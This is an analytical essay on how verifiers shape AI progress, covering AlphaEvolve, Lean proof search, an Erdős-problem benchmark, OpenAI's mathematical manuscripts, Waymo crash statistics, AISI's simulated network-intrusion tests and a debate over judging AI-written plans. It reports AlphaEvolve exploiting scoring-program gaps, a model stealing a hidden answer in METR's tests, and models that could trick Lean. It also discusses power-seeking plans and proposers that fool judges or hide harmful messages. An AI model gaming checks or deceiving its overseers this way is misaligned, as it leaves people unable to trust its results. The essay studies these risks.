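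AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding gaps in the scoring programs. Tao and his colleagues looked for a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. A convex polygon like this would settle a question that Paul Erdős asked. At first their program treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many vertices in almost the same place, so the program counted slightly different distances as equal. A program that checks an inequality only at sample points has a similar gap, because a function can violate the inequality between those points.

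The researchers could close such gaps by using exact arithmetic or by counting every doubtful measurement against the candidate. But someone has to notice the gap first, which is urgent in an evolutionary search because a program that exploits a gap scores highly and becomes a starting point for the next round. The false-accept rate therefore rises as the search goes on.

A scoring program that runs in seconds can take a long time to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Even specialists make mistakes when writing these programs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that FrontierMath: Open Problems lost two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs were too likely to miss correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*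 (2026), a solution that passes the program counts towards the headline result only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

### Searching for formal proofs

Someone proving a theorem in Lean starts with the statement as a goal. Each command, called a tactic, either settles a goal or replaces it with other goals that imply it. For example, the induction tactic can replace the goal of proving a formula for every whole number with two goals: prove the formula for 0, and prove that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Lean rejects an invalid tactic immediately. When no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks the complete proof.

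Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature*, searches for proofs much as AlphaGo Zero searched for moves. People have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary language, so the team first had a language model translate about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Many translations changed the meaning of the problem, but this did little harm because each of these still gave a problem whose proof Lean could check.

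A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how far the current goals are from a proof, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. A single tactic can leave several goals, all of which the search must prove, whereas a Go player needs only one good move. When the search proves or disproves a statement, the network trains on the result, so the next round of searches can reach slightly harder statements.

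On the hardest problems, every attempted proof may fail, which leaves nothing to train on. AlphaProof therefore generates a huge number of variants of the target problem, such as special cases and simplified versions, and trains on those it can prove. Training on the easier variants helps it prove harder ones, and eventually perhaps the target. A checker that only accepts or rejects proofs can thus still provide something like a graded signal, as long as some variants are easy enough to prove and similar enough to the target to be useful.

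At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. One solution took minutes and others took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

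A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the students' time limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and without tools, and former medallists graded them. So the generator had improved enough to beat the 2024 score without a proof assistant checking its steps.

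Research problems are much harder. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested an agent that uses language models to write proofs in Lean, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the agent attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in an open Lean collection and settled nine.

### Proving lemmas separately

Long proofs usually consist of lemmas, smaller results that together imply the theorem. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas, and a model can prove any one of them 30% of the time, at a dollar a try. If the checker judges only the complete proof, all 20 have to be right in the same attempt. The chance of that is 0.3^20, or one in 29 billion. Each attempt costs $20, so a correct proof costs about $570 billion on average.

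If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model can keep the ones that pass and retry the rest. A lemma takes 3.3 tries on average, so all 20 cost about $67.

In general, let lemma i cost cᵢ per try and succeed with probability pᵢ, and let there be k lemmas. The average cost of a proof is

(c₁ + ... + c_k) / (p₁ × ... × p_k)

if the checker judges only complete proofs, and

c₁/p₁ + ... + c_k/p_k

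if it judges each lemma. The small probabilities multiply in the first formula, while in the second each one affects only the cost of its own lemma. A lock whose dials click separately is easy to open for the same reason.

This calculation assumes that a suitable list of lemmas is already available. Lean can check that a list would imply the theorem before the lemmas are proved, because it accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof (with a warning). But this check doesn't show whether the lemmas are true. Suppose that only one list in 1,000 consists of lemmas the model can prove, and that the model abandons a list after spending $200. A proof would then cost about $200,000, nearly all of it spent on lists that fail, which is still almost three million times less than $570 billion.

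For many theorems, the main difficulty is finding the right lemmas. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out which lemmas he needs than to prove them. A model that never generates the crucial lemma will fail every time, which is the kind of structural failure that worried Habryka. Lean helps less here than a judge of unfinished answers would help with SAT, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true even if it is irrelevant to the theorem.

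### The price of a solved Erdős problem

AI companies usually announce the problems their models solved but not how many they failed on, so nobody can work out the average price of a success. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, fixes the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, and 652 of them were open in August 2026. From these, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult, each with a Lean statement.

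Five models had one attempt each to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, proving one for $247 and disproving the other for $218. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none in a combined 272 attempts.

A model that controls how Lean runs could make it accept an invalid proof, so a separate program called Comparator checked the submissions. The models worked in one sealed environment, and only the text of each proof went to another, where Comparator ran a clean copy of Lean. Comparator requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to match the trusted statement exactly. It rejects proofs that contain "sorry" or add an axiom, and it runs the entire proof through the kernel again in case the submission bypassed the kernel the first time. The models also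 couldn't steal a hidden answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, because nobody had one. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs of its own, but it expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare.

With failures capped at $300, two solutions in 68 attempts would have cost about $20,000, or $10,000 each. But OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice what the researchers had assumed, so each failed attempt cost $545 to $572. The official score leaves out a third conjecture, which Astra disproved for $405 using the extra money. These figures imply a bill of about $37,000 for three solutions, or roughly $12,000 each.

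The researchers then tried again with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, they spent more than $220,000 and solved five problems, an average of more than $44,000 each.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
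| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. In the set 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(n−1), every subset has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any set of n whole numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra's proof shows that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

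The average prices cover problems of very different difficulty. All six attempts on problem 74 succeeded. If every problem had the 3% success rate of the official run, the chance of that would be less than one in a billion. The problem was easy for Astra, which solved it for $159 on average. The 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. If those attempts were independent, their average success rate is probably below 2%, and for any single conjecture it could be zero. So $10,000 is the average price of solving some problem from the list, but spending that much on a particular conjecture may not produce a proof.

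Requiring the proof to be written in Lean may have caused some of the failures. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model had settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. So within two months, a different system settled at least some conjectures that Astra had repeatedly failed to settle. This is good evidence for Steinhardt's view that engineering can raise a tiny success probability, though the cost of building the new system isn't public.

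### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

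The figure of 4,000 matters because OpenAI had given no such total for an earlier set of results. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions with Lean proofs. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the cost per solution, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

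If each of the 372 families settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems it tried. If failures took as long as successes, each family took about 32 hours of computation including failed attempts, instead of three. Both estimates are rough. The model may have tried unusually easy problems, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

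OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but the company hasn't released the prompts. Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with Lean proofs at about 42%. That would be about 156 results if each family has one main result, and they include solutions to some of the problems in Epoch AI's set. The other 58% depend on human readers to find errors that Lean would have caught, and the first of these appeared quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October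 because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs and clarify their conditions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results were published without full verification. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

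Checking the rest by hand will take a lot of expert time. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, had thirty referees grade 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, the roughly 216 families without Lean proofs would need 430 to 650 referee reports, even if referees read only one paper per family. Experts may not be willing to write them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them.

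The collection includes claimed proofs for famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Engadget reported that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had confirmed the breakthroughs. This seems to be a mistake, because according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its participation did not validate the results.

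### What the formal statement means

A correct Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true. A person still has to judge whether the statement matches what mathematicians meant, and small mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. The statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, and a model could disprove it without discovering anything about arithmetic.

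Such slips matter most when real successes are rare. If 2% of the statements on a list are accidentally easy, and a model settles those and 2% of the others, about half of its solutions will be worthless, just as a search with a weak test suite returns many wrong programs. Bloom therefore personally reviewed all 18 of the benchmark's statements that an AI system had translated into Lean. The other 50 came from an open collection maintained by Google DeepMind.

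Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent settled nine statements from seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved. One of the others asks about the "density" of a set, which can mean several things. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the question is still open for a third.

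A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the result is true are reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

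On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It is withholding one, a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists examines it, so nobody else can check the claim. Another concerns the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed δ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps on some formulas with n variables. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI says its model has disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm that counts a formula's solutions in less than exponential time.

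If the result holds, there are algorithms with much better guarantees than Schöning's random walk for large enough formulas. They could still be far too slow to use, and P could still differ from NP. OpenAI has published the proof with a Lean version. The complexity theorists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, are coordinating the review with Ryan Williams of MIT, also a complexity theorist. Lean can check every step, but they still have to decide whether the Lean version's definitions of an algorithm and a running time match the ones in the hypothesis.

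## Driving, hacking and novels: three examples offered against the claim

Habryka's counterexamples from outside cryptography were driving without accidents, breaking into a computer system, and writing a novel as good as Harry Potter. In early 2022, he thought success at each was easy to recognise but hard for a machine to achieve, and that most real-world problems were like this. These examples are a fairer test of Steinhardt's claim than popular benchmarks because Habryka picked tasks that machines were failing at.

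### Driverless cars

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In San Francisco, they covered 70,000 driverless miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with those of people driving in the same places, at the same hours and on the same days of the week. The time of day matters because the taxis do much of their driving late at night, when human crash rates are highest. The researchers work for Waymo, but the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted their study, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

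| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

According to newer figures on Waymo's website, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

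Teoh and colleagues made an independent estimate for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 incident reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than people did. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives crash rates by city, from 76% lower than people's in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is still a preprint, and it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need those figures because it compares only the mix of crash types, and its results support the same conclusion.

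Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, because that average includes distracted people in old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. So the age of the cars explains little of the difference, though distracted drivers could still explain some of it.

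Habryka spoke of a car that has no accidents, which Waymo hasn't built. Its cars have been in about 180 injury crashes, whoever was at fault, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. At intersections, they had 15 such crashes, compared with 404 for human drivers. Nearly half of the 180 were front-to-rear collisions, which a careful driver can't always prevent. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. The figures also come from city streets with little snow, and the cars can get advice from remote staff.

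### Learning from accidents that hardly ever happen

An accident is easy to see, but checking that a driver is safe takes a great deal of driving. Even a bad driver finishes nearly every trip safely, so a safe trip is weak evidence of good driving. By Waymo's figures, a human drives about 265,000 miles on these streets between injury crashes. At that crash rate, the entropy formula gives an average of about 0.00007 bits of information per mile. At Waymo's rate, it gives a fifth of that, so the developer learns less from each mile as the car improves.

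We can calculate how much driving it takes to measure a rare failure by random sampling. If each mile has a probability p of a crash, N miles will contain about pN crashes, and chance will typically move that number up or down by √(pN). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(pN). To keep it below ε, we need

N ≈ 1/(p·ε²).

Measuring a crash rate to within 10% requires about 100 crashes. Human drivers have that many injury crashes in 27 million miles. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is based on only about three crashes so far, and measuring it to within 10% would take around nine billion miles, during which the software would change many times.

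Fatal crashes are rarer still. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Waymo concedes that it hasn't driven enough to make a statistical claim about fatal crashes.

Collecting failures on real roads also hurts people. Teoh and colleagues cite two crashes that ended driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

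Developers can get more feedback from trips that end safely. A car's sensors record how close it came to other road users and how hard it had to brake, so a developer can rank two safe trips, much as people ranked two failed backflips. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as injury crashes, developers can detect a change that halves both in a thousandth of the miles by counting near misses instead of crashes. But fewer near misses don't always mean fewer crashes. A car that brakes at every shadow will keep well clear of everything ahead, but other cars will run into the back of it.

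In a simulator, a developer can test only the dangerous moments. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child 1% of the time. On the road, that is one collision every ten million miles. A simulator that starts each run as the child appears will produce one collision every 100 runs. Multiplying the 1% by how often a child runs out gives the collision rate on real roads. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

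*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates a crash rate from only 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, about half an hour of driving, by weighting the passes and failures. Waymo has simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Estimates like these depend on the weights and the realism of the simulator, and they omit dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

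The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on predicting the behaviour of neural networks, faces the same difficulty with AI systems that would very rarely do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls random sampling "extremely slow" in such cases and gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is 10^-18, so estimating it by sampling would take roughly 10^18 samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions needs only about three million samples to estimate each one's probability separately, and can then multiply the results.

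The shortcut requires the conditions to be independent. If the second and third always accompanied the first, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Dangers on the road often occur together. Heavy rain, for example, can hide a pedestrian, blur the cameras and lengthen the braking distance.

ARC wants algorithms that use a network's structure automatically, even when the explanation is too large for anyone to read. It aims to match sampling in every case and expects to do much better on trained networks. So far it has methods that compete with sampling on simpler problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

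### Simulated intrusions

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether language models can carry out attacks on simulated company networks. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Older models such as GPT-4o stalled early in the test.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level security challenges.

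In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second test that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six, so the newer version may not be any better at "The Last Ones".

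A modest improvement at each step can make a long attack far more likely to succeed, as with a long run of correct button presses. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, with no retries, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 98.4% would raise a model's chance of completing the attack from about 1 in 1,260 to 6 in 10. Engineering may therefore turn a nearly hopeless task into a fairly routine one without any breakthrough, as Steinhardt expected.

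Hacking also gives more feedback than Habryka's description suggests. He mentioned only whether the break-in succeeds, but an intruder usually finds out whether one step has worked before trying the next. AISI also counts the steps a model completes, so developers can compare two models that both fail.

The tests were easier than many real attacks because the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert someone who then blocks the next one. Repeated sampling is much less effective when each failure lowers the chance of success.

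### Was a good novel ever easy to recognise?

The evidence on fiction comes from much shorter texts than novels. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), language models and graduates of leading American writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 people with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from a machine.

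When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the trained judges strongly preferred the human writing, but the general readers thought the machine's was better. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. They estimate that after this training, trained judges chose the machine's passage as better written 58% of the time, and general readers 70% of the time. The median cost was $81 per author.

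The first Harry Potter novel has about 77,000 words, the length of 170 such passages, and they have to form one coherent story. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that language models couldn't yet keep a plot coherent over thousands of words by themselves. The models they tested are now old, so current ones may do better, but a good imitation of half a page is weak evidence that a model can write a whole book.

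I don't think Habryka was right that a novel of this quality is "very easy" to recognise. About a dozen publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, and judging manuscripts is part of their job. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' first experiment, general readers barely agreed with one another about quality. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08, while the trained judges' was 0.41. If people in both groups choose each side about equally often, two general readers agree 54% of the time and two trained judges about 70%, compared with 50% by chance.

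*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) examines blind judgments of short stories from earlier studies. It attributes the studies' conflicting results to differences in what readers care about, which varies partly with their expertise. If so, adding more readers won't settle which of two stories is better until someone decides whose preferences to use.

Judging whole novels would also take a long time. At 250 words a minute, one reader needs about five hours to read a book as long as the first Harry Potter, and ten hours to compare two. If 58% of readers prefer one of them, distinguishing that from an even split takes about 150 readers and 1,500 hours of reading. The author would still not know which chapter to rewrite. Steinhardt's claim was about problems where someone can already tell good answers from bad, so slow progress on novels is weak evidence against it.

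### What the progress took

Machines have become much better at driving and hacking than Habryka expected. He wrote that "our prior should be on this not working out", and within five years they were doing both well under favourable conditions. Two examples can't establish a general rule, but these are stronger evidence than most because he chose them himself.

The progress depended on more than the verifier. Driving software that began with random steering would crash almost immediately, and a crash detector wouldn't show it how to drive. Waymo also had detailed sensor records and simulated driving. The language models in AISI's tests had learned from huge amounts of text before they attempted an attack, and the fiction models improved after training on the authors' own books.

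The "some amount of engineering work" also took a lot of time and money. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Investors have since put more than $10 billion into Waymo. Infobae reports over 500,000 paid rides a week. At that rate, $10 billion comes to about $380 a ride over one year, or $38 over ten years. Waymo can spread its costs this way because every ride uses the same software.

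## Plans that people must judge

Someone has to read a plan to cure cancer and think through its consequences to judge whether it is good, because no test suite can check that. This takes ten hours in Habryka's example, and the reader may still miss something. So in the case that started the dispute, checking a plan is very slow, and the reader might approve a harmful one.

### Why good plans might be rare

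In the conversation that Raemon recounts, Wentworth argues that if all possible plans to cure cancer were sorted by how likely each is to work, most of those near the top would rely on something that pursues goals by predicting what its actions will lead to. Such a planner usually gathers money and power first, because they help with almost any goal. It takes little information to describe this way of pursuing goals, but a great deal to describe what people value. Wentworth concludes that most plans that involve gathering power will do it in ways that people would hate.

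To express this in bits, suppose that a plan is a series of yes-or-no choices, and that a working plan is acceptable to people only if K further choices come out right. Then a fraction 2^-K of the working plans is acceptable. If K is 166, that is about one in 10^50, a figure that came up in the thread. Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about power-seeking, thought that even an imbalance of 10^50 might be too small, because for some classes of goals the imbalance grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. Nobody has estimated K for cancer plans.

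Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that the argument has the same form if we replace "cure cancer" with "beat a chess grandmaster" or "take over the galaxy". It clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. So the counting argument can't show that plans for curing cancer are dangerous until someone explains how curing cancer differs from playing chess. One reply was that a chess program can only output moves, whose legality is easy to check, whereas a plan for the real world can affect anything. This seems right, and it suggests that designers can make good plans more common by restricting what the generator may propose, as in tailcalled's example of chemical mixtures, though a tight enough restriction might also rule out every cure.

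Soares raised a different problem, that nobody can write out a complete plan for a long research project. A plan with 50 experiments, each with two possible results, needs about a million billion branches. A plan short enough to read has to leave some decisions to a person or AI system who will make them when the results come in. The judge then has to assess that person or system, and ten hours with the document may not help with that. Soares did think that a cure for cancer might not need a plan of this kind.

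### A model that imitates the judge

Because people judge plans slowly, Steinhardt proposed training a neural network on a person's verdicts and having it judge the plans instead. If the network took a second per plan, a thousand machines could judge ten billion plans in four months, compared with 11 million years for the person. One person would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to produce a thousand verdicts for training.

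The network will also make mistakes, and it is very hard to find out how many. If the person rejects another 1,000 plans and the network rejects all of them too, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the network passes fewer than 0.3% of bad plans. If one plan in ten billion is good, a network with that error rate passes 30 million bad plans for each good one. To show in the same way that the network passes fewer than one bad plan in ten billion, the person would have to judge 30 billion bad plans, which would take 34 million years.

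It is better for the person to read only the plans the network passes. If it passes every good plan and one in a million bad plans, she has to read 10,000 bad plans for each good one. That would take 100,000 hours, or a year for fifty people.

This scheme removes the network's errors but not hers. A network that imitated her perfectly would pass every harmful plan that she would pass, so her second look would not catch any of them. Training a generator to score well with the network would also make such harmful plans more common, for the same reason that optimizing a learned reward too hard lowers the true reward.

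### One harmful plan in a million

A commenter in the thread calculated the effect of such errors. Suppose that the judge passes every good plan and wrongly passes one harmful plan per million bad plans. If there are 100 bad plans for each good one, the judge passes 100 × 10^-6 harmful plans per good plan, or one for every 10,000 good plans. If there are 10^50 bad plans for each good one, the judge passes about 10^44 harmful plans per good plan. This calculation uses the false-accept formula, with harmful plans in place of wrong programs.

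Steinhardt replied that this would put a fixed limit on what any judge can achieve. Someone who wrongly passes one bad plan in 128 could never provide more than seven bits of selection, but in practice people get many more by double-checking and combining several sources of information. If the checks are independent, their false-accept rates multiply. Nine checks that each pass one bad plan in a million would together pass one in 10^54, which is enough even when there are 10^50 bad plans for each good one. The extra checks take little work, because almost every bad plan fails the first.

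The other commenter replied that the checks are not independent, and expected that for complicated plans the number of checks needed, and probably the number of different kinds of check, would grow faster than in proportion to the complexity. Neither gave numbers, but a simple model shows how much this matters.

Let s be the share of harmful plans that fall in a shared blind spot, meaning that every check passes them. Let a be the chance that any other harmful plan passes a single check, independently of the rest. The chance that a harmful plan passes k checks is then

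s + (1 − s)·a^k.

Suppose each check still passes one harmful plan in a million, but one in a thousand of these mistakes comes from the shared blind spot, so s is one in a billion. The table shows how many harmful plans pass for each good plan when there are 10^50 bad plans for each good one.

| Number of checks | Independent checks | Checks with a small shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^44 | 10^44 |
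| 2 | 10^38 | 10^41 |
| 5 | 10^20 | 10^41 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 10^41 |

The second check helps, but further checks add almost nothing, because a^k soon becomes negligible while s doesn't change. Any number of checks can supply at most log2(1/s) bits, or about 30 in this example. The errors that all the checks share set this limit, so Steinhardt was right that the error rate of a single check doesn't set it.

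The size of the blind spot in the table is invented, and the real one could be much larger or smaller. But the example bears on Steinhardt's opening remark that it hardly matters whether 1% or .00000001% of plans are good. With the same blind spot and enough checks, about ten million good plans pass for each harmful one if 1% of plans are good, but about ten harmful plans pass for each good one if .00000001% are. Even a searcher with unlimited time would therefore be much worse off when good plans are that rare.

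There are reasons to expect larger blind spots when AI systems write the plans. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss AI systems that do alignment research, but most of their points apply to other plans that people judge:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Copies of a model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Asking a second copy to check the first may add little.
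- An AI system may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people add up evidence. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.001%. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and would all miss the danger if it were wrong, the chance is at least 5%. Someone who treated these studies as independent would underestimate the risk at least 5,000-fold, even though each study may be sound by itself. In physics, later experiments usually expose errors like this. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a mistaken safety verdict would lead people to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone found the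 error.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Wentworth argued that many people are wrong to take for granted that judging a plan is easier than writing one. Some appeal to the belief that P ≠ NP, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP shows at most that checking is easier than solving when checking is already easy. He gave an example where checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops running), but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

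Paul Christiano, first author on the backflip paper, replied that we don't have to judge every program. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one whose behaviour he can't work out, he can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but he can ask for a taller one. He based his belief that checking is easier on ordinary experience, such as reviewing papers and choosing software, and not on complexity theory.

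Other commenters thought the halting example misrepresented NP, where the verifier receives a proof along with the answer. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a large number is the product of exactly two primes without being given them. A verifier who has the primes can check quickly. Someone who writes a halting program usually knows why it halts and can supply the reason along with the program.

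A judge of cancer plans could likewise require a clear argument that each plan is safe, and reject any plan without one. Rejecting some good plans is tolerable if enough other good plans come with clear arguments. But some true claims may have no short proof. One commenter gave the example of a claim that a plan contains no hidden message with disastrous effects. Someone who finds such a message can show it to the judge, but if there isn't one, there may be no short way to prove its absence.

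Wentworth's main worry was a proposer who wants to fool the judge. Asking for a clearer plan may then produce one that only looks clearer. He thought, for example, that it is easier to write secure software than to check that someone else's software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to inspect everything. But he proposed using a second AI system to look for flaws. Even a security hole that is very hard to find is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, since they can demonstrate the attack. He asked for an example of a hole that is hard to confirm even then.

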